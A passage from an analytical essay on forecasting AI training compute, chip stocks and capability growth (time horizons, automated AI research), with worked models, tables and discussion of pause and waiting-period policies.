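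Forecasters should say whether they are reporting a mean or a median and calculate it from the paths for that horizon. The median is usually better for compute. A mean of 4.4 billion mainly reflects the upper tail, which ten years of data hardly constrain.

### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

All four conditions concern how a forecaster's numbers relate to each other. Patton and Timmermann point out that forecasts for an invented series unrelated to the real one would pass the tests that don't use outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin make a similar point about someone who updates perfectly but has a mistaken idea of how the evidence arises.

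A model of the world economy shows how large the gap between consistency and accuracy can be. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, the economy's growth rate depends on its size:

$$\text{growth rate} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

Here $y$ is gross world product, $s$ and $\delta$ are constants, and $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to size. Roodman estimated $B$ at 0.55, so doubling the economy increases the first term by 46%.

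The model runs in continuous time, which lets it use observations 5,000 years apart at the start of the record and nine years apart at the end. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a less technical account, describes simulating 10,000 complete histories. Each history uses its own draw of the model's parameters throughout, and the percentiles for every date come from these same histories.

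If the growth rate keeps rising as output grows, output reaches infinity on a finite date. In simulated histories starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Before 2047 the median level of output is finite, but the mean is infinite because some histories have already exploded. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast of infinite output. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used an earlier version of the equation, without random shocks, to predict an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

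Roodman also checked the model against history by fitting it only to data before a given date and then forecasting the next observation. If the model were right, the outcomes would be spread evenly over the predicted percentiles, with no pattern from one to the next. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were above the 90th. After 1990, four outcomes in a row were at low percentiles. The model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution three times in a row, even once the data included its beginning, and then predicted faster and less steady growth in recent decades than actually occurred.

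## Forecasting compute

"AI compute" can mean the size of the largest training run, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, or the total computing power of all installed chips. All three are growing exponentially, but at different rates, and a slowdown affects them at different times. A forecaster therefore has to choose one before choosing a forecasting model. The table gives recent estimates from Epoch AI's trends page and its *Data Insights*.

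| Quantity | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times a year | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date | 2.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year and chip sales 2.5x, the ratio of training compute to chip sales will grow 16-fold in four years. Longer training runs can explain part of that increase, but runs can't lengthen indefinitely.

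### How a change in sales reaches the installed stock

If few chips are retired, each year's installed capacity is the previous year's capacity plus that year's chip sales. Suppose capacity and sales have both been growing sixfold a year, and sales growth suddenly drops to 2.5-fold a year. Sales are still large relative to capacity, so capacity grows 3.9-fold in the first year after the change, then 2.9-fold, 2.6-fold and 2.5-fold. Someone tracking only capacity would see a slowdown spread over three or four years.

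Growth in chip sales slowed similarly. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the slowdown came at the start of 2024, the same arithmetic gives a 2.7-fold rise in the stock in the year to mid-2026, close to the estimated 2.6.

A long-run average hides this slowdown. In chip data from January 2026, Epoch AI found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow about 119-fold in the four years from mid-2026. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, capacity would grow only about 41-fold.

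The stock also smooths out annual noise in sales. When the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, each year's sales make up 60% of the stock at the end of that year, so sales that fall 20% short leave the stock 12% short. If sales then return to their old path, the shortfall shrinks to about 5% after one year and 2% after two. A trend shift in sales, by contrast, eventually passes through to the stock in full.

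### The 2023 surge and a possible lull in 2026

The drop from sixfold growth looks more like the end of a growth shock than a trend shift. One very successful product caused the shock, which followed a period of nearly flat sales. In the January 2026 data, Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only from the equivalent of about 71,000 H100 chips to 77,000 between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. Over the following year, combined sales by Nvidia and Google rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents a quarter to 534,000, and H100-class chips accounted for 88% of the increase.

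The same data could mislead anyone testing for a break in the trend. AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in the first quarter of 2024, when total sales seem to jump 73% from the previous quarter. Sales by Nvidia and Google, the two companies already in the data, rose only 30%.

Growth may have slowed again since 2024, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter. If this is a lull, sales should rise sharply once Rubin ships in large numbers.

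Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, shipments would grow 16-fold in a year. But the increase of a million H100-equivalents added less than 7% to the world's stock, which had already passed 15 million according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

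### How much of the gain in inference capacity will last?

Running an AI agent depends on how quickly chips move data as well as how quickly they calculate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares growth in the capacity to run agents with the 2.6-fold growth in raw 8-bit computing speed. The capacity measure also counts memory and communication between chips, and newer chips do much better on both.

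Much of the difference between 2.6 and 4.6 is probably a one-off gain from replacing one generation of chips with another. Suppose the newest chips do four times as much agent work per unit of raw speed as older ones, and their share of the stock's raw speed rises from 20% to 60% in a year. Average agent work per unit of raw speed then rises from 1.6 to 2.8 times the older chips' level. This 1.75-fold gain would account for nearly all of the difference. Replacing the remaining old chips would add only another 1.4-fold gain, and the gains would then stop until a better generation arrived.

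Some of the extra growth could last longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1 times a year and its computing speed 3.4 times. Capacity can grow at the faster rate while memory is the bottleneck, but computing speed eventually limits it to the slower rate. The temporary advantage is only about 1.2-fold a year, compared with the 1.8-fold difference Li found.

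Growth of 4.6-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 450 over four years. If raw speed instead grows 2.6-fold a year and a single 1.4-fold gain remains, the four-year factor is about 65.

### Training compute since 2010

Epoch AI's study of training compute, the main historical one, covers models released from 2010 to May 2024. It recommended summarizing recent growth as a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Growth among the ten largest models slowed to a factor of 4.2 a year around 2018, but the date is uncertain, with an 80% interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

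The data also can't show what kind of change it was. One fit bends the trend line in 2018, and another also lets the line shift to a new level. Without the two AlphaGo systems, both clearly fit better than a single straight line, and their BIC scores differ by less than 2 points. The bent line gives growth of 4.2 times a year after 2018, while the version with a shift gives 4.8 because it attributes part of the slowdown to a one-time change in level. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of about four.

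Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that training runs in the early 2010s used little of the available computing power, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it, but beyond about 10²² operations they needed large dedicated clusters. Language models later slowed in a similar way. Training compute for the largest ones grew much faster than for other AI models until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the overall frontier and growth slowed to about 5x per year. In both cases, a forecaster who knew how much room was left for rapid growth could have expected a slowdown, though perhaps not its date.

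Epoch AI still estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, but the largest known runs have grown more slowly. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ in March 2023. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 3.0 a year between the two models, or 0.48 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70.

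If annual growth shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM, and the error in each of the two compute estimates does too, growth of 0.48 OOM a year is about 2.2 standard errors below 0.70. This would be fairly strong evidence of a slowdown if the record were complete. But about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models, so GPT-6 Astra may not be the largest run.

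### Where the growth comes from

If developers keep their chips equally busy, the compute used in a training run is

$$\text{spending on chips}\times\text{performance per dollar}\times\text{length of the run}$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Epoch AI has estimates for performance per dollar and run length, so growth in spending is the remaining term.

| Component | Growth per year | OOM a year |
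|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips for the run | 2.4 times | 0.38 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.17 |
| Run length | 1.4 times | 0.15 |
| Training compute | 5 times | 0.70 |

Epoch AI also reports that the cost of a training run is growing 3.5 times a year. If that cost is based on hourly chip prices, it already includes the effect of longer runs, which is consistent with 2.4 × 1.4 being about 3.4. A forecaster who multiplied the growth rates of cost, performance per dollar and run length would then count run length twice and get compute growth of more than 7 times a year.

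The components can also affect each other. When chips improve rapidly, continuing to train on old ones becomes less attractive, which could shorten training runs. A simulation that draws each component independently would miss this, so it could overstate the uncertainty about their product.

Growth in the largest run's compute can also be split into growth in the world's stock of chips, the length of the run, and the share of the stock it uses. The stock grows 2.6 times a year and runs get 1.4 times longer, so 5-fold annual growth requires the share to rise by about 37% a year. The share is still small, since a 100-day run of GPT-6 Astra's size would need about 275,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, which is under 2% of the stock of 15 million.

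A developer's own supply of compute is a tighter limit. Using figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing only 2.2 times a year. Even with longer runs, 5-fold annual growth in training compute would require the fraction of the stock used for training to rise by about 60% a year. A fraction that starts at 25% would reach 75% in a little over two years. Epoch AI expected that developers could maintain 5-fold growth this way for another one or two years.

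Reinforcement learning has faced the same limit. In early 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep scaling up this training at their current rate for only one or two years before running short of chips.

Spending is the largest component and probably the hardest to predict. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their combined operating cash flow in that year's third quarter. After that, further growth depends more on borrowing and on investors' patience. But AI developers have not slowed down yet. Epoch AI's November estimates show compute spending quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Both are growing faster than chip sales, so they are taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI notes that if they come to use most of the world's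 AI chips, their growth will depend much more directly on total production.

### When training runs stop getting longer

The limit on run length comes from the cost of starting too early. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model on a fixed date. A longer run has more time to compute, but it has to start with older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, a run of length $T$ is worth

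$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

which is largest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI uses growth of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 times for chip performance per dollar. Then $g$ is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The limit on the length of training runs depends on how fast the field advances. The best length falls to 5.7 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year and rises to 12 months if they improve only twofold. Faster algorithmic progress could therefore shorten runs and slow the growth of training compute.

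Epoch AI's central estimate is that training runs will reach their length limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute will grow by 0.15 fewer orders of magnitude a year unless developers add chips faster, because runs will no longer be getting longer.

Uncertainty about when the limit takes effect adds about 0.18 OOM of uncertainty to the final level, because the interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 years and each year of delay adds 0.15 OOM. This contribution stops growing once the limit has taken effect. Whether developers will make up for the lost growth matters more, because a difference of 0.15 OOM a year continues to accumulate.

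Training runs may be lengthening more slowly than 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from runs of about 100 days, based on models such as GPT-4 and Grok-3, which came out almost two years apart. In its median forecast, run length grows only 13% a year at first, because competition could push developers to release models more often. At that rate, runs wouldn't reach nine months until about 2033, and compute growth would fall by only 0.05 OOM a year when runs stopped lengthening.

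### Lead times

Larger investments take longer to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's lead-time analysis gives the estimates below.

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
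| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year of delay. The delays accumulate because investors also want to see what one round earns before paying for the next. Without these delays, OpenAI's stock of compute, worth $15 billion in mid-2025, would grow 2.2 times a year and reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the delays push that date to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI expects the slower compute growth to slow capability progress too.

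The predicted slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's compute spending, which is tripling each year. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be half as large as it estimated, and that builders can sometimes beat the usual schedule. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Near-term forecasts are easier because data centres that will open next year are already under construction. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had forecast that 43 gigawatts would open that year, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25. If those campuses open on schedule, the hundreds of other sites SemiAnalysis tracks would have to add almost nothing for Gerstner's guess to be right.

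Construction plans can also give an early sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current leader, Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028, but the trend would require two more doublings by then, to 6 million. An unannounced expansion could close the gap, though there is little time left to build one.

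A change in investment today will barely affect capacity for a year or two. The forecaster can therefore use a small variance for growth over that period and a larger one afterwards. The risks are skewed towards less capacity, because an owner can cancel or delay a half-built data centre much faster than anyone can build a new one.

### Scenarios and sampled growth rates

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of how many models will exceed compute thresholds represents uncertainty about investment with three scenarios. The cluster for the largest training run in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median and $1 trillion in the aggressive. The forecast accounts for uncertainty about chip performance and run length by sampling from a range of possible growth rates.

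Scenarios can describe a trend shift and its cause. In the conservative one, developers finish the clusters they are building, AI progress disappoints, and investment levels off. But Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios "plausible extremes" and gives them no probabilities, so they don't form a prediction interval. The conservative case already looks too low. One site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, has an estimated capital cost of $35 billion, and Colossus 2 has about twice its computing capacity. (The scenario counts only the hardware used for a single run, so the comparison isn't exact.)

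Epoch AI also checked the scenarios against the supply of electricity. Training every model in the median scenario would take about 50 gigawatts in 2030, compared with forecasts of around 100 gigawatts for all AI. The scenarios in an earlier draft needed too much power, so Epoch AI reduced the median cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. This is a sensible way to trim an upper tail, but the power forecast can change. If more than 40 gigawatts of capacity come online in 2027 alone, 100 gigawatts will probably be too low for 2030.

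Sampling one growth rate per simulation produces a probability distribution, but the rate never changes within a simulated future. The method covers the possibility that growth has been 4x a year all along, but it leaves out futures in which growth slows from 5x a year now to 3x a year in 2029.

### A projection to 2030

The projection below starts from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations in September 2026. It assumes that compute grows by 0.70 OOM a year until May 2027 and by 0.55 OOM a year afterwards, because training runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate for the lost growth. The starting estimate has a standard error of 0.15 OOM, and growth shocks have a standard deviation of 0.15 OOM a year.

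For each simulated future, the fixed-rate version draws one error in the growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.05 OOM a year. The drifting version uses the Kalman filter's larger standard error for the current rate, 0.125 OOM a year, and adds drift of 0.08 OOM a year.

| September | Central estimate (operations) | 90% interval, fixed rate | 90% interval, drifting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.8–9.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7–10.7 × 10²⁷ |
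| 2028 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 0.5–4.3 × 10²⁸ | 0.4–6.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10²⁹ | 0.4–8.2 × 10²⁹ | 0.15–24 × 10²⁹ |

The intervals are almost the same for 2027. By 2030, the top of the interval is about 19 times the bottom if the rate is fixed and about 160 times if it drifts. The spread in Epoch AI's investment scenarios falls between these, with the largest cluster 33 times the smallest. Treating the May 2027 date as uncertain would widen both intervals only slightly.

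Future drift accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the drifting version's 2030 forecast. More than half comes from uncertainty about today's growth rate. For a four-year forecast, better data on recent training runs could therefore help more than a better estimate of how often trends shift.

The upper end of the drifting interval is hard to reconcile with the supply of chips. A nine-month run of 2.4 × 10³⁰ operations would need about 260 million H100-equivalents at 40% of peak speed. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year from 15 million at the start of 2026, the world will have about 1.1 billion by September 2030, so one run would use nearly a quarter of them. A forecaster who thinks that share is too large should discard simulations with runs that large or give them less weight.

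The lower end is easier to believe. If the true growth rate is the 0.48 OOM a year measured from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and growth later slows as assumed, training compute in 2030 will be about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations, which is below the fixed-rate interval but inside the drifting-rate one.

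## Forecasting capability

If compute growth slows after 2027, AI capabilities will probably improve more slowly, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to make up for the slowdown. A forecaster can extend a capability trend without modeling these causes, or model the causes and derive the trend from them. With either method, published forecasts usually treat the pace of progress as unknown but don't model random changes in it.

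### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons and converts it to a date by guessing what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

The trend can bend because growth in compute and staff slows, because AI speeds up research, or because each doubling of the horizon takes more or less progress than the one before. The model combines these by making the horizon depend on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Each simulation draws its own parameters, and the spread of the results gives the forecast. Only some parameters come from data, and the rest are guesses.

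In December 2025 the median for the present doubling time was 5.5 months. Another parameter sets how the doublings change. If the first takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

$$d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

The table shows the result for a first doubling of 5.5 months, assuming that effective compute grows steadily.

| $r$ | Three doublings | Ten doublings | Infinite horizon |
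|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 months | 55 months | Never |
| 0.95 | 15.7 months | 44 months | 110 months |
| 0.9 | 14.9 months | 36 months | 55 months |

An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which is why the authors prefer a value below 1. Measurement error could easily hide the differences in the first column, but they matter a great deal to the forecast. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, replacing the accelerating trend with a plain exponential moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about 4 months then brings it back to 2030.

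In the model, AI speeds up research in two ways. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gets more out of each one. These gains are limited because new ideas get harder to find and experiments still need compute. The group's previous model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Correcting that mistake, and expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding, moved the forecast date for a similar milestone about two years later.

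The model also allows for an explosion after full automation but doesn't assume one. With median parameters, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

### Does an uncertain rate cover a temporary acceleration?

When the model came out, one reader objected that the recent speedup might be temporary, because companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base and couldn't keep multiplying it once it used a large share of their compute. Kokotajlo had made much the same point and expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. One of his co-authors replied to the reader that the uncertainty about the present doubling time already covered a temporary speedup, and that a doubling time of 5.5 months was slower than the recent trend.

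The reply works fairly well for a single forecast. Suppose horizons double every 4 months for one year and every 7 months after that.

| Years ahead | Actual doublings | Fixed 5.5 months | Fixed 4 months | Fixed 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 8.6 |

A fixed doubling time of 5.5 months gives horizons that are too short by a factor of 1.8 after one year and too long by a factor of 2 after five. Doubling times of 4 to 7 months give a range of horizons that contains the outcome at both dates.

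After a year with three doublings, a forecaster who treats the growth rate as fixed will move their estimate of the doubling time towards 4 months and apply it to every later year. If the estimate reaches exactly 4 months, the five-year forecast is too high by a factor of 35. This error arises because the first year's growth was good evidence about the rate at the time but almost no evidence about how long that rate would last.

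In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened the median doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland. They gave three reasons: METR's new version showed a faster trend, newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had re-examined the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

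Progress has stayed fast since then, so the revision looks good so far. But none of the three reasons bears on whether it will stay fast.

The AI Futures Model lets growth slow within a simulation as compute and staff grow more slowly. It does not include random changes in the relationship between those inputs and capability, such as another advance on the scale of reasoning models. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself asked whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of a change in slope. With a 10% chance each year, 41% of five-year paths would contain at least one such change.

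### The August forecast and the November surprise

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had two ways to forecast the Automated Coder besides time horizons. One used AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they preferred the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

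Choosing a doubling time involved separating a temporary jump from the underlying growth rate. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. But Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so part of the rise came from one unusually strong model. Correcting for this gave about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

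All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, but their full forecasts were still very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led Lifland and colleagues to infer that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. Even in the most aggressive of the August forecasts, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. Although the three methods had agreed on a date, the forecasts all shared an error.

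The evidence for the speedup is hard to check because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen.

To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations from the old model that matched the new estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for an AI researcher better than the best human team. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast became slower, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly between May and November than in most of the simulations that reached 1.7.

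Selecting simulations keeps the forecast consistent, but it can only choose among futures that the model contains. If AI's contribution jumped for a reason outside the model, the selected simulations will match the jump by using extreme parameters and will keep those parameters in every later year, which repeats the fixed-rate problem. Matching 1.7 exactly also ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. It would be better to weight every simulation by how well it fits METR's whole range for the total speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, which would keep more of the slower futures.

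### A model that ties capability to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if compute growth halves, growth in time horizons will halve too.

Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, so $AC$ is effective compute. $E$ is the compute developers use for experiments. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much additional experimental compute helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

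When experimental compute grows steadily, the second equation settles into a state in which algorithms improve at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, that can happen only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute,

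$$\text{horizon growth} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times\text{compute growth}$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for 1% more training compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projection up to 2030, reported by *The Information* in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly. AI would then be able to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

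The second delay is much longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later than 50%, so more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a third of its old rate in 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two years. A milestone that was three and a half years away takes ten and a half, a delay of seven.

As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly the same. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute raised this to 95%. The returns to compute appeared to fall at the top of the range. Allowing for this makes the projected delays longer, from two years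 to seven for one-week tasks.

### Objections to proportional growth

Horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so any input that also grew steadily over those years would look proportional to them. The data therefore can't show that compute caused the growth in horizons, and that conclusion comes from the model. The comparison within families is better evidence about training compute, but it covers only two families and can't test how compute affects algorithms.

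Growth in time horizons has also sped up. METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half the figure for its whole record, so under a strictly proportional model, compute growth must have more than doubled. Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no such increase. Spending on experiments may have risen faster, but the simpler explanation is that something other than total compute changed.

The most important assumption is that compute, rather than research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their forecast as valid only until such an acceleration begins.

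Another check includes human labour, using estimates that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6 times a year. Under these assumptions, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This is reassuring as long as human researchers do the work.

A slowdown in compute growth is less reassuring if AI adds to research labour. Suppose compute growth halves on a log scale, from 5 times a year to 2.2. By the same equation, horizons would stay on trend if effective research labour grew 8.4 times a year instead of 1.6. No company can hire that fast, but AI might add that much labour. Anthropic's employees estimated their coding uplift at about 4 times in April 2026, and by November its staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. If taken at face value and combined with hiring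 at OpenAI's rate, these figures imply that effective research labour is growing about 10 times a year.

Self-reports probably shouldn't be taken at face value, and these two may not measure the same thing. An earlier METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection effects made those figures too low.

### Does AI's help have to keep growing?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to account for the doubling. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about 4 to 9 times.

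That would be enough only at the start, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. AI would have to help more and more to keep up the new pace unless compute also grew faster. Cotra therefore estimates today's uplift at perhaps 10.

Whether AI's boost to research keeps growing helps distinguish a growth shock from a trend shift. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as fast and then stops getting more useful. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, algorithms end up about 4.3 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, then improve at the old rate. In the long run, horizons are only about twice as long as they would have been. If the boost keeps multiplying, the growth rate stays higher, and a forecaster should treat it as a trend shift.

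The numbers depend on uncertain estimates of how much labour and training compute matter. Still, the calculation suggests that measuring whether AI's help is still growing is more informative about 2030 than measuring how much it helps today.

### Simulating compute and capability together

When compute growth changes in a simulated future, capability growth should change in that same future. One simple way to arrange this is

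$$q_t = \kappa\,c_t + a_t + \eta_t$$

where $q_t$ is growth in the log time horizon, $c_t$ is compute growth, $\kappa$ is the effect of compute, $a_t$ is everything else that affects the growth rate, including AI's help with research, and $\eta_t$ is a growth shock.

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.8, compute grows by 0.70 OOM a year, and $a_t$ is zero. Horizons then grow by 0.56 OOM a year. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, horizon growth falls to 0.28 OOM a year. By the start of 2030, horizons are 0.56 OOM below the old trend, or 3.6 times shorter.

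If the forecaster instead simulates compute and capability separately and pairs the results, half of the paths with slow compute will have above-average capability growth. Each forecast may be sound alone, but the combinations will be wrong. The earlier compute projection with a drifting rate had a standard deviation of about 0.67 OOM for 2030. With $\kappa$ at 0.8, that uncertainty in compute adds 0.54 OOM of uncertainty to the horizon. If other causes add 0.4 OOM, the correlation between compute and the horizon is 0.8. The chance that both end up in their slowest tenth is then about 6%, compared with 1% in separate simulations.

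Simulating capability and compute separately exaggerates the chance that a very capable model will use little compute. If a regulator uses training compute to decide which models to inspect, these simulations would lead it to overestimate how many dangerous models the rule will miss.

The drift variance also needs adjusting, because using the full historical value would count compute shifts twice. If horizon growth has historically drifted by 0.10 OOM a year and compute growth by 0.08, compute accounts for 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.064 OOM, of the drift in horizon growth. Subtracting the variances leaves 0.077 OOM for everything else.

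A fuller simulation would go year by year. For each year, it would draw compute growth, add the help from existing AI, calculate the new capability, and let that capability affect the next year's investment and research. It would also include a lag between buying chips and releasing a model, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out. The effect $\kappa$ is also uncertain, so each simulated path needs its own draw of it.

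### A six-week delay is not a slower trend

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). How much should this delay change a capability forecast?

The pause discussed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* would delay dangerous capabilities very little, according to Lifland (2026). The median delay in the AI Futures Project's modelling is 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Research continues during the pause, so the postponed training run can presumably start with better methods.

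Six weeks of normal progress equals 1.6 points on the ECI. If Anthropic's next model would have set the record, the pause could leave the record about that much lower than it would otherwise have been until the model is released. After the release, a lasting delay of two or three days leaves a gap of only 0.1 points. A forecaster who didn't know about the pause might mistake the missing release for slower growth and lower the forecast for every later year.

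A six-week stop in all research would have been a negative growth shock. The path would have shifted six weeks later, and the level would have stayed 1.6 points below the old path. If the growth rate had fallen instead, the gap would have kept widening.

Another policy would come closer to changing the growth rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates the effects of applying these waits throughout the period when AI is automating research.

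| Policy | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The wait delays the later milestone more than the earlier one because it holds research back again with every new model, whereas a one-time delay would postpone both by about the same number of days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found the same pattern for superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, in which a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days.

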